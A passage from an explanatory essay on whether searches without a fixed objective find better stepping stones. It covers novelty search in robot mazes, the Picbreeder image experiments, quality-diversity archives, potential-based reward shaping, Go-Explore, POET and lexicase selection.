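| Search signal | Medium maze, average evaluations | Hard maze, average evaluations |
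|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the exit | 55,066 | solved in only 4 of 30 runs |
| Waypoints on the true route | 22,594 | 26,954 |
| Novelty | 22,116 | 33,320 |
| A person's choices, with help from novelty search | 6,729 | 7,481 |

Search guided by the waypoint score pursued the exit throughout and did about as well as novelty search. The fitness-based search therefore failed because it measured progress in a straight line, ignoring walls, not because it pursued the exit.

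This comparison also gives a strong reason to try novelty search when the route is unknown. Someone has to know the route to place the waypoints, and novelty search did about as well without that knowledge.

The volunteers did three to four times better than novelty search alone in both mazes. Nobody gave them a formula, but they had been asked to solve the maze and could see all of it, including the exit. In the hard maze, about 12% of their choices were for the search that optimises closeness to the exit. Woolley and Stanley present the result as a success for searching without an explicit objective, but it seems more natural to say that the volunteers pursued the goal with good judgement.

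Woolley and Stanley answer that the route through the maze differs from the route through the space of possible networks, and that the waypoint search, which had the maze route built into its score, was much slower than the volunteers. People could also notice when a robot was looping or doubling back, which is hard to put into a score. This is good evidence that human judgement added something beyond the map, but it isn't evidence that the volunteers did better because they lacked a goal.

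### When does novelty search lose its advantage?

Woolley and Stanley's repetition closely matched the original numbers, but Stanley was involved in both studies. Herel, Zogatova and colleagues ran a more independent test in *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2022). They rebuilt the mazes and used a simpler evolutionary method that mutates the weights of a fixed-size network. In the hard maze, novelty search succeeded in 23 of 50 runs and fitness-based search in none. In an even harder maze, novelty search succeeded in 14 runs and fitness-based search again in none.

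The ranking is the same as in the original study, but novelty search succeeded in 46% of runs in the hard maze, down from 97.5%. Each run tested a similar number of robots, so that doesn't explain the drop. The original result may have been higher because Lehman and Stanley used NEAT, which tries simple networks before complicated ones, an order they believed helps novelty search. The robots and their sensors also differed, so we can't be sure.

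Herel and colleagues then ran tests on simplified versions of seven Atari games, using each game's score as the fitness. Novelty search did better than fitness-based search in four games and worse in three. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, fitness-based search scored nothing and novelty search averaged 22 points. In Space Invaders, fitness-based search averaged 43 and novelty search only 14. Herel and colleagues observe that fitness-based search tends to win in games without pronounced local optima. This matches the bit-string problems, where ignoring which score is better helped only when the score was misleading.

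Someone who doesn't know whether a fitness score is misleading might still want to give it some weight. Several researchers have tried combining fitness with novelty, with varying results. Lehman and Stanley report that Jean-Baptiste Mouret replicated their maze results in 2009 with a different evolutionary algorithm. In his experiments, novelty alone found solutions fastest, but combining it with fitness produced more exact ones.

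According to *NOVELEAT*, a student paper on combining the two kinds of search, Giuseppe Cuccu and Faustino Gomez (2011) simply added the two scores with a weight w:

score = (1 − w) × fitness + w × novelty

They got the best performance with w between 0.4 and 0.9, so in their case a mixture did better than novelty alone.

Herel and colleagues combined a reward for closeness to the exit with their own reward, Sugar Search, which scatters tokens at random over the maze and gives a robot a point for each token it is the first to collect. This encourages exploration without measuring novelty. In the medium maze, every run succeeded, and an equal mixture of the two rewards took 5.4 generations on average, compared with 11.7 for Sugar Search alone. In the hard maze, the equal mixture was also faster, at 122 generations against 153, but it succeeded in only 30 of 50 runs, compared with 35 for Sugar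 Search alone. These averages exclude failed runs, so the mixture may look faster partly because difficult runs were left out. With three quarters of the weight on closeness, only 26 runs succeeded.

Together, these studies suggest that giving a misleading score some weight can still help. The score can speed up a search that would succeed anyway, though it increases the risk of getting stuck when the deception is severe. Even the narrow conclusion therefore doesn't require removing the goal from the search signal entirely.

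### Where the goal survived

The final goal affected the novelty runs in several ways, even though it never affected a robot's novelty score. Most obviously, every robot in the mazes still had to go through a success test. Likewise, the figure of 4.04 metres for the walking robots exists only because someone measured how far they walked and picked the best. This had to be done separately because novelty search itself rewards a new way of falling over as much as a good stride.

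The goal also shaped the behaviour description. Lehman and Stanley explain that they chose the robot's final position because the robot had to reach a certain place and its route didn't matter. Someone with no goal in mind would have had no reason to prefer final position to average speed or the number of turns. Kistemaker and Whiteson point out more generally that whoever chooses the description must know which features of behaviour affect fitness, though not how those features affect it.

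Finally, the robots could sense the goal. Four of the ten sensors in the original mazes indicate the direction of the exit, so a network can evolve to steer by it regardless of what the search rewards. When Herel and colleagues removed all the sensors from robots trained with Sugar Search, the average time to solve the medium maze rose from 11.7 generations to 96.1, and in the hard maze from 153 to 1,155. They removed the wall sensors as well, so we can't tell from this test how much the direction of the exit contributed by itself.

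The experiments support the narrow conclusion when closeness to the goal is misleading, the possible behaviours are limited, and someone can say which features of behaviour matter.

The experiments give the middle conclusion only slight support. Novelty search spreads its robots more evenly through a maze, so it probably also produces robots that can reach many other places. Lehman and Stanley mention that an experimenter may sometimes want to collect all the interesting behaviours instead of finding the best one. For someone with that goal, the 39 successful runs would be only a small part of what the search achieved. But the experimenters counted arrivals at a single exit, so we don't know how much else of value either search produced.

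None of the experiments tested a system without a fixed goal, which the strong conclusion would require. Random selection did poorly, but it had no standard for choosing between robots, and a defender of the strong conclusion wants standards that develop. The volunteers came closer, since they could change their minds after every generation about what looked promising. They were the fastest of all, but they had the same goal throughout, which was to get a robot to the exit.

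## What do the Picbreeder images show?

Picbreeder, a website that ran from 2008 until about 2016, shows better than the mazes what a search can find without a set target. Visitors bred pictures by choosing the parents of each new generation, and they produced recognisable butterflies, cars and skulls. Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, set six of these pictures as targets for Picbreeder's algorithm, and it failed in 94 of 120 runs.

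### How people bred pictures

Each picture on Picbreeder comes from a small neural network called a compositional pattern-producing network, or CPPN. The network takes the coordinates of a point and its distance from the centre, and returns the shade or colour of that point. Running it for every point draws the whole picture. Each node in the network applies a simple function, and some of these produce regular patterns. A bell curve centred on the middle of the picture has the same value at equal distances to the left and right, so a pattern built on it alone is symmetrical. A sine wave produces a pattern that repeats.

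A user saw 15 pictures at a time and picked one or more as parents. The site then made small changes to the parents' networks and showed the offspring. It used NEAT, the network-growing algorithm from the original maze experiments. Users could publish a picture they liked, and anyone else could branch from it by starting a new session with that picture as the ancestor.

The standard example of a stepping stone in this literature is the lineage of one picture, the Skull, which took 74 generations across all the users who contributed to it. Its ancestors include pictures that look like a crescent, a donut and a dish, none of which suggests a skull. Woolley and Stanley say that users chose these pictures for their own appeal. Features that users selected, such as left-right symmetry, could still carry over into all the pictures that descended from them. A search that ranked pictures by their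 likeness to a skull would have been unlikely to keep the dish.

### Six pictures become targets

Woolley and Stanley ran their experiment on the site's own software but replaced the human user with a score. They increased the population from 15 to 150 and did 20 runs for each target, allowing each run 30,000 generations.

The score compares a candidate with the target at each of 128 × 128 pixels. It also compares how sharply the shade changes between neighbouring pixels. If c is one of these values in the candidate and t is the same value in the target, then:

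difference = 1 − e^(−5|c − t|)

fitness = 1 − (average difference)²

A perfect copy has a fitness of 1. If every value were off by 0.1, the average difference would be about 0.39 and the fitness about 0.85. A run succeeded if its fitness rose above 0.75. Woolley and Stanley also checked this threshold by looking at the pictures.

In the table, the figures in brackets describe the original picture on Picbreeder, and the others are averages over successful runs.

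| Target | Runs that reached it | Generations | Functions in the network | Connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 14 of 20 | 3,774 (1) | 19.5 (6) | 23.4 (5) |
| Crescent | 11 of 20 | 3,500 (12) | 20.3 (7) | 26.4 (7) |
| Eye | 1 of 20 | 4,840 (12) | 18 (10) | 24 (16) |
| Warp | 0 of 20 | none (5) | none (9) | none (12) |
| Butterfly | 0 of 20 | none (90) | none (25) | none (75) |
| Skull | 0 of 20 | none (74) | none (23) | none (57) |

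Woolley and Stanley conclude that the algorithm failed to find the pictures again because they had been made into objectives. They add that the problem gets worse with more ambitious and complicated objectives. Warp doesn't fit that pattern well, because it originally took fewer generations than the Eye and has a smaller network, yet no run reached it.

### What the failures count against

Every run used similarity to one picture as its search signal. Woolley and Stanley give two answers to the objection that their similarity measure was poor. First, when they gave the algorithm the right network structure for the Simple picture, so that it only had to adjust five weights, it succeeded in 19 of 20 runs, with a median of 135 generations. Second, they argue that a more accurate measure would do even worse, because it would more heavily penalise about the first seven generations on the way to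 the original Eye, which look nothing like an eye.

This is a good argument against ranking pictures by likeness in this kind of search, but it doesn't show that having a target does harm. Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2019), in *Are quality diversity algorithms better at generating stepping stones than objective-based search?*, later kept the targets but used a search method that maintains a large collection of good but different candidates. They report that it matched pictures bred by users far better than a search that only followed the score.

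Even the claim about better measures now looks doubtful. In *Towards Stepping Stones in Goal-Directed Search*, Dean and Cheney tried to copy five pictures, including the Skull and the Butterfly. They replaced the pixel comparison, which had left ordinary NEAT stuck on simple, blurry images, with a similarity measure closer to human perception. NEAT then reached an average similarity of 0.44, where 1 is a perfect match. Adding gradient descent, which adjusts all the weights to reduce the error, raised this to 0.62, and richer inputs to the network raised it to 0.71. The copies were still approximate, and a picture of a dolphin remained hard to match, but the improvements came from a search with a fixed target.

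The most direct counterexample comes from a study that Stanley and Lehman co-wrote. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) used gradient descent to train a network to match the Skull point by point, and the copy looks identical to the original. Likeness to the Skull therefore misleads a search that makes random changes to a growing network, but it can work well for gradient descent. The trap score's effect also depended on the kind of search.

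Gradient descent had some help. Kumar and colleagues first rearranged the original network into regular layers, then kept that layout and started again from random weights. Gradient descent failed on the irregular network that NEAT had grown. The training also used the finished picture as a target, so error could be measured at every point. A laboratory looking for a cure has no such target. This difference also limits what the 2011 experiment can show, since its failed runs were attempts to copy finished pictures too.

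### The targets were chosen afterwards

The Simple picture shows a more basic problem with the comparison to the original discoveries. Picbreeder "found" it in one generation because it was one of the site's random starting pictures, and any other random picture would have done just as well. Similarly, one deal is enough to get some hand of thirteen cards, but getting a particular hand named in advance takes about 635 billion deals on average, even though naming the hand doesn't make the dealer any worse.

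The Skull isn't a random picture, because people selected its ancestors, but the same problem applies. Woolley and Stanley argue that the Skull can't be difficult for NEAT, since it took only 74 generations of 15 pictures each. That is 1,110 pictures, while a single failed run could go through 4.5 million. But the 74 generations include only the line that happened to lead to the Skull. They leave out the sessions that led elsewhere, any of which might have produced a picture that researchers later picked as a target.

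*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of 9,758 published pictures and reports an average session of slightly more than 20 generations. At 15 pictures per generation, the whole search covered an estimated three million pictures, about the same order of magnitude as one failed run. Only some of those pictures came before the Skull, so finding it took fewer than the full total. The site's users got thousands of published pictures out of the three million, which is more impressive than finding the Skull alone.

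Measuring how often an undirected search reaches a skull would require restarting Picbreeder many times and counting the skulls. Woolley and Stanley say that breeding the Skull again from scratch is virtually impossible, even for a person, and offer this as evidence that users had no special insight into where the search was going. That difficulty also suggests that undirected breeding would rarely reach the same picture again, so the experiment doesn't show that ignoring the target is a better way to get it.

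They reply that repetition is the wrong standard, because nature has never produced the same organism twice in separate lineages, and "Once, after all, is enough for nature." They argue that Picbreeder's value lies in consistently producing interesting pictures, whichever ones they are. I think this is the right way to defend the site, but it gives up the claim about reaching a given goal and relies on the claim about unspecified discoveries, which needs its own evidence. One website with one history can't show how consistent the process is.

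### Starting again with AI models as users

Earle and colleagues ran something close to the missing repetition of Picbreeder. They rebuilt it and replaced its users with vision-language models, AI systems that work with both images and text. The models had no target picture. They chose pictures to breed from, published pictures, rated them and branched from one another's work. Earle and colleagues repeated each setting six times, with 2,000 sessions in each run.

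One score measures, for each of 1,824 everyday objects, how closely the best match in a collection resembles it. The other measures how widely a model's captions for the pictures range. Higher is better on both.

| Who made the choices | Match to everyday objects | Variety of captions |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random choices) | 0.080 | 0.692 |
| One model, default settings | 0.087 | 0.696 |
| The same model with 100 personalities | 0.089 | 0.710 |
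| The same model with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.734 |
| People on the original site | 0.089 | 0.730 |

The results give some support to Woolley and Stanley's reply. Fresh runs without a target again produced recognisable things, and did so more reliably than random choices. One run produced a car, as the human users had, though not the same car.

However, the scores make the models look better than they were. With default settings, the models tended to publish dozens of small variations on the same form, such as a fox or a fishbone. Giving them different personalities increased the variety, but with many personalities, around 10 to 20% of the collection was noisy patterns nobody could interpret, and these seem to have raised the caption score. Earle and colleagues still find the human collection more diverse and evocative. These results come from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the later Gemini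 3 Pro did worse, so newer models won't necessarily close the gap.

None of these runs had a common target, so its absence can't explain why some went better than others. The results depended on who was choosing, how much the choosers differed, and how much memory they had. Models shown only the current set of pictures kept publishing duplicates, while models shown ten earlier steps filled their collections with pictures of soda cans seen from above.

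The two cars also complicate the claim that stepping stones don't resemble what they lead to. The human lineage went from a face to an eye to a frog to a car, which fits the claim. The models' lineage went from an abstract bird to a car seat, a dashboard, a hood ornament and then a car. Most of those steps are obviously related to cars, so a search that favoured car-like subjects might have kept them. Earle and colleagues picked these two lineages as an illustration, so we don't know how common either pattern is.

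### Did the users have goals?

The site set users no target, but they often had one. Woolley and Stanley acknowledge that some came with objectives. Earle and colleagues mention one prolific user, BurnedDirt, who concentrated on clean shapes and straight lines, and others who kept returning to insects or faces. Users could also change targets. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, an egg mutates into something like a teapot, and the user can then start pursuing the teapot.

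Picbreeder had many goals, some of them short-lived, but no common final goal. The images can't show whether a single searcher should work the way a whole community does.

Users' experience does seem to favour broad aims over specific ones. Woolley and Stanley report that people who wanted a particular kind of picture, such as a flower, often found the site frustrating, while novices they encouraged to breed images without expectations frequently found something appealing within 10 to 30 generations. But the comparison is uneven, because someone who will accept any appealing picture is easier to please than someone who wants a flower. A fairer test would have independent judges rate everything both groups produced, including whatever the flower-seekers came across along the way.

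Even if the broad aim won that test, it would still be an aim, and it could have stayed the same for as long as the site existed. Huizinga, Stanley and Clune write in *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System* (2017) that users select what they find pleasing or interesting, and that there is no "target image" to find. That is compatible with a fixed aim such as "make a picture that somebody finds interesting". Picbreeder therefore offers some support for the middle conclusion, but none for the strong one unless the users' standards also changed and the change helped.

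### Does the route affect the quality of the result?

Woolley and Stanley also reply that "how something is evolved matters", even when a search reaches its target. They point out that the successful copies of the Simple picture used about 23 connections on average, while the original needed five. They say the copies' networks are larger because a search for likeness rewards small local repairs, which turn the network into a patchwork.

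The sizes of the evolved networks may owe a good deal to the algorithm's settings and the thousands of generations it ran. Woolley and Stanley print the final networks from ten of the twenty failed Skull runs, and these average 20.5 functions and 26.4 connections. The successful Crescent runs average 20.3 and 26.4. The networks seem to have ended up at about the same size whatever the target, too big for a crescent and with less than half the connections of the original Skull. A run of the same length without any target would have helped to separate the effects of the settings and run length from those of the target.

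Kumar and colleagues make a stronger case by looking inside the networks. Every node in a CPPN responds to each point of the picture, so its activity can be drawn as a picture too. In the original Skull network, most of these inner pictures are orderly, and symmetry appears in the early layers. In the network trained to copy the Skull, the inner pictures are a disorganised patchwork, and the two sides match only at the final layer. Kumar and colleagues call the second structure a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because the network handles the same idea in several separate places, and entangled because things that should be independent affect one another.

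They then changed one weight at a time. In the original network, changing some weights widens the mouth or makes the skull wink while leaving the rest of the image largely intact. In the copy, changing any weight distorts the picture in a meaningless way. This makes the copy a much worse starting point for anyone who wants to build on it to draw a different face.

It is less clear that the goal caused the difference. The original network grew from a small one under NEAT while people judged it at every step, whereas the copy had a fixed layout and started from random weights. Kumar and colleagues say they are not arguing that Picbreeder's search is superior, and they allow that other uses of gradient descent might avoid the problem. Breeding without a target doesn't guarantee a good structure. Dean and Cheney note that Huizinga and colleagues found the Picbreeder dolphin to score low on all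 three of their measures of orderly structure.

Both Skulls also pass the same success test, because the test depends only on the finished picture. If we want a network that somebody can adapt later, "draw this skull" is an incomplete goal. We could add adaptability to the goal, or add something to the search signal that favours orderly structure.

In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), including Lehman and Stanley, trained one network to draw the Butterfly and a second to compress and reconstruct the first network's inner activity. The first network also had to keep that activity easy to compress. It drew almost the same picture as a network trained in the ordinary way, but its inner patterns followed the butterfly's symmetry much more closely.

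That judgement rests on looking at the patterns, so Sheppard and colleagues also tried the method on a task they could measure, a form of division with remainders. With the extra signal, a network took about a twelfth of the usual number of steps to learn to solve problems it hadn't seen. The 2025 study had raised the possibility that only an open-ended search could produce well-organised networks. Sheppard and colleagues think gradient descent may also produce them with the right extra signal, and the target never changed in their experiments.

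## Can a search keep its final goal and still find the stepping stones?

A search can keep a fixed final goal and still find the stepping stones to it if it selects which candidates to keep by something other than their closeness to the goal. The trap function is small enough for an exact proof of this. Several algorithms published since 2015 take a similar approach to harder problems, keeping a score or a task fixed while storing candidates that selection by score alone would discard.

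### An archive that escapes the trap

In the trap function, the best string is all 1s, and every other string scores better the fewer 1s it has. With strings of 20 bits, steepest ascent can't move from all 0s. A search that starts there can keep an archive with 21 cells, one for each possible number of 1s, instead of a single string. At each step, it picks a stored string at random, flips one of its bits at random and scores the result. If the cell for the new string's number of 1s is empty, the search stores the string there. Otherwise it keeps whichever of the two strings scores higher. It stops when a string scores the full 20 points.

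One flip changes the number of 1s by exactly one, so the archive fills from the bottom up without gaps. Suppose the stored string with the most 1s has i of them, out of n bits. The archive then holds i + 1 strings, and it can fill a new cell only by flipping a 0 in that top string. The search picks the top string with probability 1/(i + 1) and then hits one of its 0s with probability (n − i)/n. The average wait is the reciprocal of the product:

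expected wait = n(i + 1)/(n − i)

To get the total, add up the waits from i = 0 to i = n − 1. If j = n − i is the number of 0s left in the top string, this becomes:

expected total = Σ n(n + 1 − j)/j, for j = 1 to n

= n[(n + 1)Hₙ − n], where Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n

For n = 20, Hₙ is about 3.598 and the total is about 1,111 evaluations, compared with 1,048,576 possible strings. The first new cell takes one evaluation and the last takes 400 on average.

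The final goal stayed the same, and the trap score still determined success. But the score did not affect which strings the archive kept, because all strings with the same number of 1s have the same score.

Bossek and Sudholt (2023), in *Runtime Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms*, proved a more general result for a version that can flip several bits at once. If a problem's score depends only on the number of 1s, this kind of archive finds the best string in O(n² log n) evaluations, however misleading the score is.

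### Most archives would stay stuck

The result depends on how the archive sorts its strings. Suppose it has only two cells, one for strings that begin with 0 and one for strings that begin with 1, and keeps the best-scoring string in each. A search that starts from all 0s soon fills the second cell with a 1 followed by nineteen 0s, which scores 18. No other string that begins with 0 scores higher than all 0s, and only the goal could replace the string in the second cell. The goal differs from that string in 19 positions, so a search that flips one bit at a time never reaches it.

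Adding cells doesn't necessarily help. If the archive sorts by the first ten bits, it has 1,024 cells, but each keeps the string whose other ten bits are all 0. The search would then have to flip all ten of those bits at once.

| What the archive sorts by | Cells | Outcome, starting from all 0s |
|---|---|---|
| First bit | 2 | stuck for good |
| First ten bits | 1,024 | stuck for good |
| Number of 1s | 21 | reaches the goal in about 1,111 evaluations |
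| The whole string | 1,048,576 | can't get stuck, but may have to store most of the strings |

Sorting by the number of 1s works because it gives each step of the route its own cell. Choosing that description takes knowledge of the problem, and someone who was certain that only the number of 1s mattered could skip the archive and test one string for each number of 1s, which takes 21 evaluations. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, make the same point about archives in general. An archive is useful when we can recognise a behaviour but can't produce it on demand. If we could produce a candidate with any behaviour we liked, we could try the behaviours one by one.

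The objective itself can sometimes supply this knowledge. In the trap function, every number of 1s has a different score, so an archive with one cell per score would keep the same strings as an archive with one cell per number of 1s. The misleading score works as a label as long as the search doesn't use it to rank strings. It works here because strings with the same trap score are the same number of flips from the goal, but not every objective makes a good label. Distance from the exit was a poor one for the maze robots.

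Bossek and Sudholt acknowledge this limit, noting that their result isn't robust because swapping the meaning of 0 and 1 at some positions invalidates the proof. A search can also be misled within a single cell. In the 20-bit archive, the cell for ten 1s covers 184,756 strings, and in another problem the best of those might be as hard to find as the original goal.

### Extra rewards that leave the goal unchanged

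A theorem from reinforcement learning shows exactly how a programmer can change the search signal without changing what counts as success. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. When a long task gives a reward only at the end, programmers often add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called shaping.

Shaping can easily change the goal by accident. Toryn Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), describe a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a target but didn't penalise it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius. In Klassen's simplified version, each step loses the agent 1 point and each step towards the goal earns a bonus of 3. A step forward and a step back together gain 1 point, so the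 agent does best by repeating them forever and never reaching the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and when the agent moves from s to a new state s′, add:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, the weight given to a reward one step later compared with the same reward now. Without discounting, γ is 1 and the bonus is the rise in potential. In the bicycle example, a step back now loses the 3 points that the step forward gained, so the round trip loses 2 points overall, as it did without the bonus.

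The best policy (the best rule for choosing actions) stays the same because the bonuses cancel out. In the discounted total, each state's potential comes in once with a plus sign, when the agent arrives, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. After T steps, what remains is:

total bonus = γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

If the task ends in a state with zero potential, or goes on so long that discounting shrinks the first term to nothing, only −Φ(first state) remains. Every policy that starts from the same state gets this amount, so the bonuses can't change which policy is best. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that, without further knowledge of the problem, no other form of added bonus is guaranteed to preserve the best policies. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later characterised all the changes to a reward that do preserve them.

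The theorem is about which policy is best, and it assumes the agent has enough time and computing power to find it. It holds for any potential, including one that leads an untrained agent the wrong way. Klassen suggests basing the potential on an estimate of how well the agent can do from each state, and notes that a perfect estimate would make learning easy. But a perfect estimate would require knowing the solution. In one experiment by Ng and colleagues, the estimate came from the distance to the goal across an open grid. In Lehman and Stanley's hard maze, such a potential would reward entering the dead ends. Following the route to the exit would still be the best policy, but the agent could take a very long time to discover it.

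Wiewiora's proof in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* makes this limit easier to see. For several learning methods, adding these bonuses has the same effect on learning as starting the agent with different estimates of how good its actions are. The potential is therefore a first guess, which saves time if it is good but which the agent has to correct through experience if it is bad.

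### Why an agent with a fixed goal explores

Shaping does not explain why an agent with only one goal would try something that looks worse. The statistician I. J. Good gave a general answer in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967), where he proved that an agent maximising expected utility never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before it chooses, and expects to gain if some possible result would change its choice.

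Suppose a laboratory has two compounds and can develop only one. Compound A would help 40 out of every 100 patients. Compound B has a one-in-four chance of helping all 100, and otherwise helps nobody. Without a test, the laboratory should develop A, since B helps only 25 on average. A test that showed whether B works would let it develop B if the result was good and A if it wasn't:

expected number helped = ¼ × 100 + ¾ × 40 = 55

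The test is worth up to 15 extra patients per hundred, even though it examines the compound with the worse prospects. The laboratory wants to help as many patients as possible throughout, and it explores because it expects to choose better afterwards.

In general, if a is an action, e a result and U the utility:

average over e of [max over a of E(U | a, e)] ≥ max over a of E(U | a)

The left side can't be smaller, because the agent could always ignore the result and do what it would have done anyway.

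This removes one reason for thinking that a fixed goal rules out exploration, but it depends on strong assumptions. Gathering the evidence must take no time or resources, or these must be subtracted from the gain. The agent must expect to update its beliefs correctly and keep the same utility function, and gathering the evidence mustn't change what its actions will achieve. The agent also needs a probability for every possible result and an expectation of how each would affect its choice.

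Stanley and Lehman could object most strongly to that last assumption. The laboratory in the example already suspects that B might be a cure, but nobody who kept the dish-like picture on Picbreeder was estimating its chances of leading to a skull. An agent could still give some weight to the general fact that odd results sometimes turn out to be useful, and so have a reason to keep some of them, though the theorem doesn't specify which ones.

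The computation needed to look further ahead also grows quickly. If an agent can choose among ten experiments at each stage, each with two possible results, planning ten stages ahead means considering 20^10 sequences, or about ten trillion. Stepping stones often become useful only after many stages, so any real agent has to replace this calculation with a rule of thumb, such as keeping an archive of varied candidates.

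### MAP-Elites and changes of target

The best-known method of this kind is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune presented in detail in 2015. The user chooses a performance score and a few features, such as a robot's height and weight, and divides the range of each feature into intervals to form a grid. The algorithm keeps the best candidate it has found for each cell. It repeatedly picks a filled cell at random, makes a slightly changed copy of the candidate there, and measures the copy's performance and features. The copy takes the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or holds a candidate that performs worse.

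Each candidate has to beat only the one in its own cell, so a fast, heavy robot can't replace a slow, light one. The performance measure stays the same throughout the search. Lehman and Stanley argued for this kind of local competition in 2011, and Mouret and Clune adopted it.

Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on neural networks that take input from an eight-pixel retina and must detect whether there is an object on both the left and the right side. A network's score is the percentage of the 256 possible patterns it classifies correctly. The features were the network's connection cost and how far it divides into separate modules, on a 512 by 512 grid. In 20 runs per method, MAP-Elites did significantly better than an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, random sampling and a version of novelty search with local competition. It found better networks across the grid, and its best network also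 beat the best from the ordinary evolutionary algorithm, which selected only for score. These results come from a preliminary draft, and Mouret and Clune warn that the data may change.

The ancestry of the networks suggests why. Most parents were fairly close to their offspring on the grid, and none in the sample was more than half the grid away. But the lineages of four of the best networks, which Mouret and Clune traced back to the start, had often passed through many different regions. A search that tried to improve only one region could have missed those routes.

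Mouret and Clune call one form of this "goal switching", in which a candidate bred from one cell turns out to be the best yet for a distant one. They report that Nguyen and colleagues tested the idea directly in 2015 and got better candidates from MAP-Elites than from a separate search for each cell. The intermediate targets switch, but the user's final goal, a good candidate for every cell, stays the same throughout.

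Simply adding novelty to a score can lose these benefits. Meyerson and Miikkulainen (2017), in *Discovering Evolutionary Stepping Stones through Behavior Domination*, show that in several such combinations, a slight change in one candidate can make the algorithm delete a valuable candidate at the other end of the range. In their alternative, one candidate can outrank another only if its advantage in score is at least as large as the difference between their behaviours.

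Meyerson and Miikkulainen tested the new method on an artificial landscape shaped like a series of claws. Each claw has a middle toe with the highest score and two lesser toes, and only a cross between the tips of the lesser toes reaches the next claw. After 10,000 steps, a search that followed the score had reached an average score of 2.55 over ten runs, compared with 6.49 for novelty search and 22.41 for the new method. But when they stretched one dimension of the behaviour description a hundredfold, the new method fell to 9.57, close to novelty search's 9.36. A version that adjusts its own balance between score and novelty did better, reaching 15.68.

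Theoretical results came later. In 2023, Bossek and Sudholt knew of only one earlier analysis of how long such algorithms take. *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (2024) examined the set cover problem, which means choosing the cheapest collection of sets that together cover all m elements. A MAP-Elites archive sorted by the number of elements covered finds, in a reasonable expected time, a collection costing at most ln m + 1 times the minimum. Under a standard assumption, this is close to the best that any fast method can guarantee. The number of elements covered is itself a measure of progress, so here again the theorists knew what to sort by.

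### Go-Explore and POET

Stanley and Lehman helped build two striking systems that store stepping stones. One of them, Go-Explore, published in 2019 by Adrien Ecoffet, Joost Huizinga and colleagues, was built to get high scores in video games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to climb ladders, avoid enemies and collect keys for a long time between rewards. It therefore doesn't fit Quanta Magazine's (2019) description of the stepping-stone principle as creative exploration in place of optimising for a specific goal.

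Go-Explore shrinks each screen to an 11-by-8 image with eight shades of grey and groups screens that then look identical into one cell. For each cell, it stores a route to it. It picks a cell, preferring ones it has seldom visited, returns the game to that point and tries random actions from there. It adds any new cells to the archive, and replaces an old route if it finds one that scores higher, or that scores the same but is shorter. Afterwards, it trains a neural network to reproduce the best routes reliably.

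The trained networks averaged more than 43,000 points, nearly four times the previous best result. Defining the cells by the character's position, the room, the level and the keys it held raised the average to more than 650,000. The best run reached nearly 18 million, against a human record of about 1.2 million. The game's scoring was the same in both versions, so the roughly fifteenfold improvement came from a better description of what to store.

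The first version could reset the game to any saved point, an advantage that real-world experiments lack. A version published in 2021 could instead learn to play its way back to a saved point. Systems built on language models have since used the same idea of returning to stored candidates.

POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer), published by Rui Wang, Lehman, Clune and Stanley in 2019, stores tasks as well as solutions. It trains simulated two-legged walkers on obstacle courses with gaps, stumps, steps and rough ground, with a separate walker for each course. It periodically alters existing courses to make new ones, keeping those that differ from earlier courses and are neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers. It also tests walkers on each other's courses and replaces a course's walker if another does better there.

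In one case, a walker on flat ground had settled into dragging itself along on one knee. A copy of this walker on a course with stumps had to learn to stand up to get over them. After POET moved the copy back to flat ground, the copy soon outperformed the original. The goal on flat ground was the same before and after the copy's time on the stump course.

Wang and colleagues then took hard courses that POET had solved and trained new walkers directly on them. On three such courses, the best of five attempts scored below 40, where 230 counted as success. They also tried a direct curriculum that started on easy ground and moved step by step towards the target course, but it couldn't reach the hardest courses.

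This is good evidence that a planned sequence of easier tasks can be worse than a varied collection. But it has the same weakness as the Picbreeder experiment. POET had already solved the target courses, so the comparison doesn't show how often it would solve a hard course chosen beforehand. POET's set of courses also changes, while its method of scoring a walker and its rule for admitting courses stay fixed. That makes it closer to an example of a broad fixed goal than of a specific one.

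### Splitting up the score

Lexicase selection goes further in keeping the original goal, because it gets its variety from parts of the goal's score. It suits problems where a candidate has to pass many tests. Ordinary methods add up the results, so a candidate that does very well on one test and badly on the others ranks below one that is mediocre on all of them. Lexicase selection shuffles the tests each time it needs a parent. It keeps only the candidates that do best on the first test, then the best of those on the second, and so on until one is left. This means a candidate that does well on only one test can still be selected when that test comes first.

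Hernandez, Lalejini and Ofria (2021), in *An Exploration of Exploration*, tested the limits of this with an artificial problem that has many uphill paths. The paths all look the same at the start, so a search can identify the longest only by following them. Tournament selection, which picks the best overall scorer from a small random group, soon settled on one path and got stuck. With populations of 500, lexicase selection came close to the best possible result with 10, 20 or 50 paths, did fairly well with 100, and did much worse with 200 or more.

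Hernandez and colleagues suggest an explanation based on chance. With 500 selections per generation and N tests, the probability that a given test never comes first is:

(1 − 1/N)^500

The search has about a 1 in 25,000 chance of losing the one specialist it needs with 50 tests, and about an 8% chance with 200. Larger populations helped, but adding tests for novelty didn't, and could make the results substantially worse.

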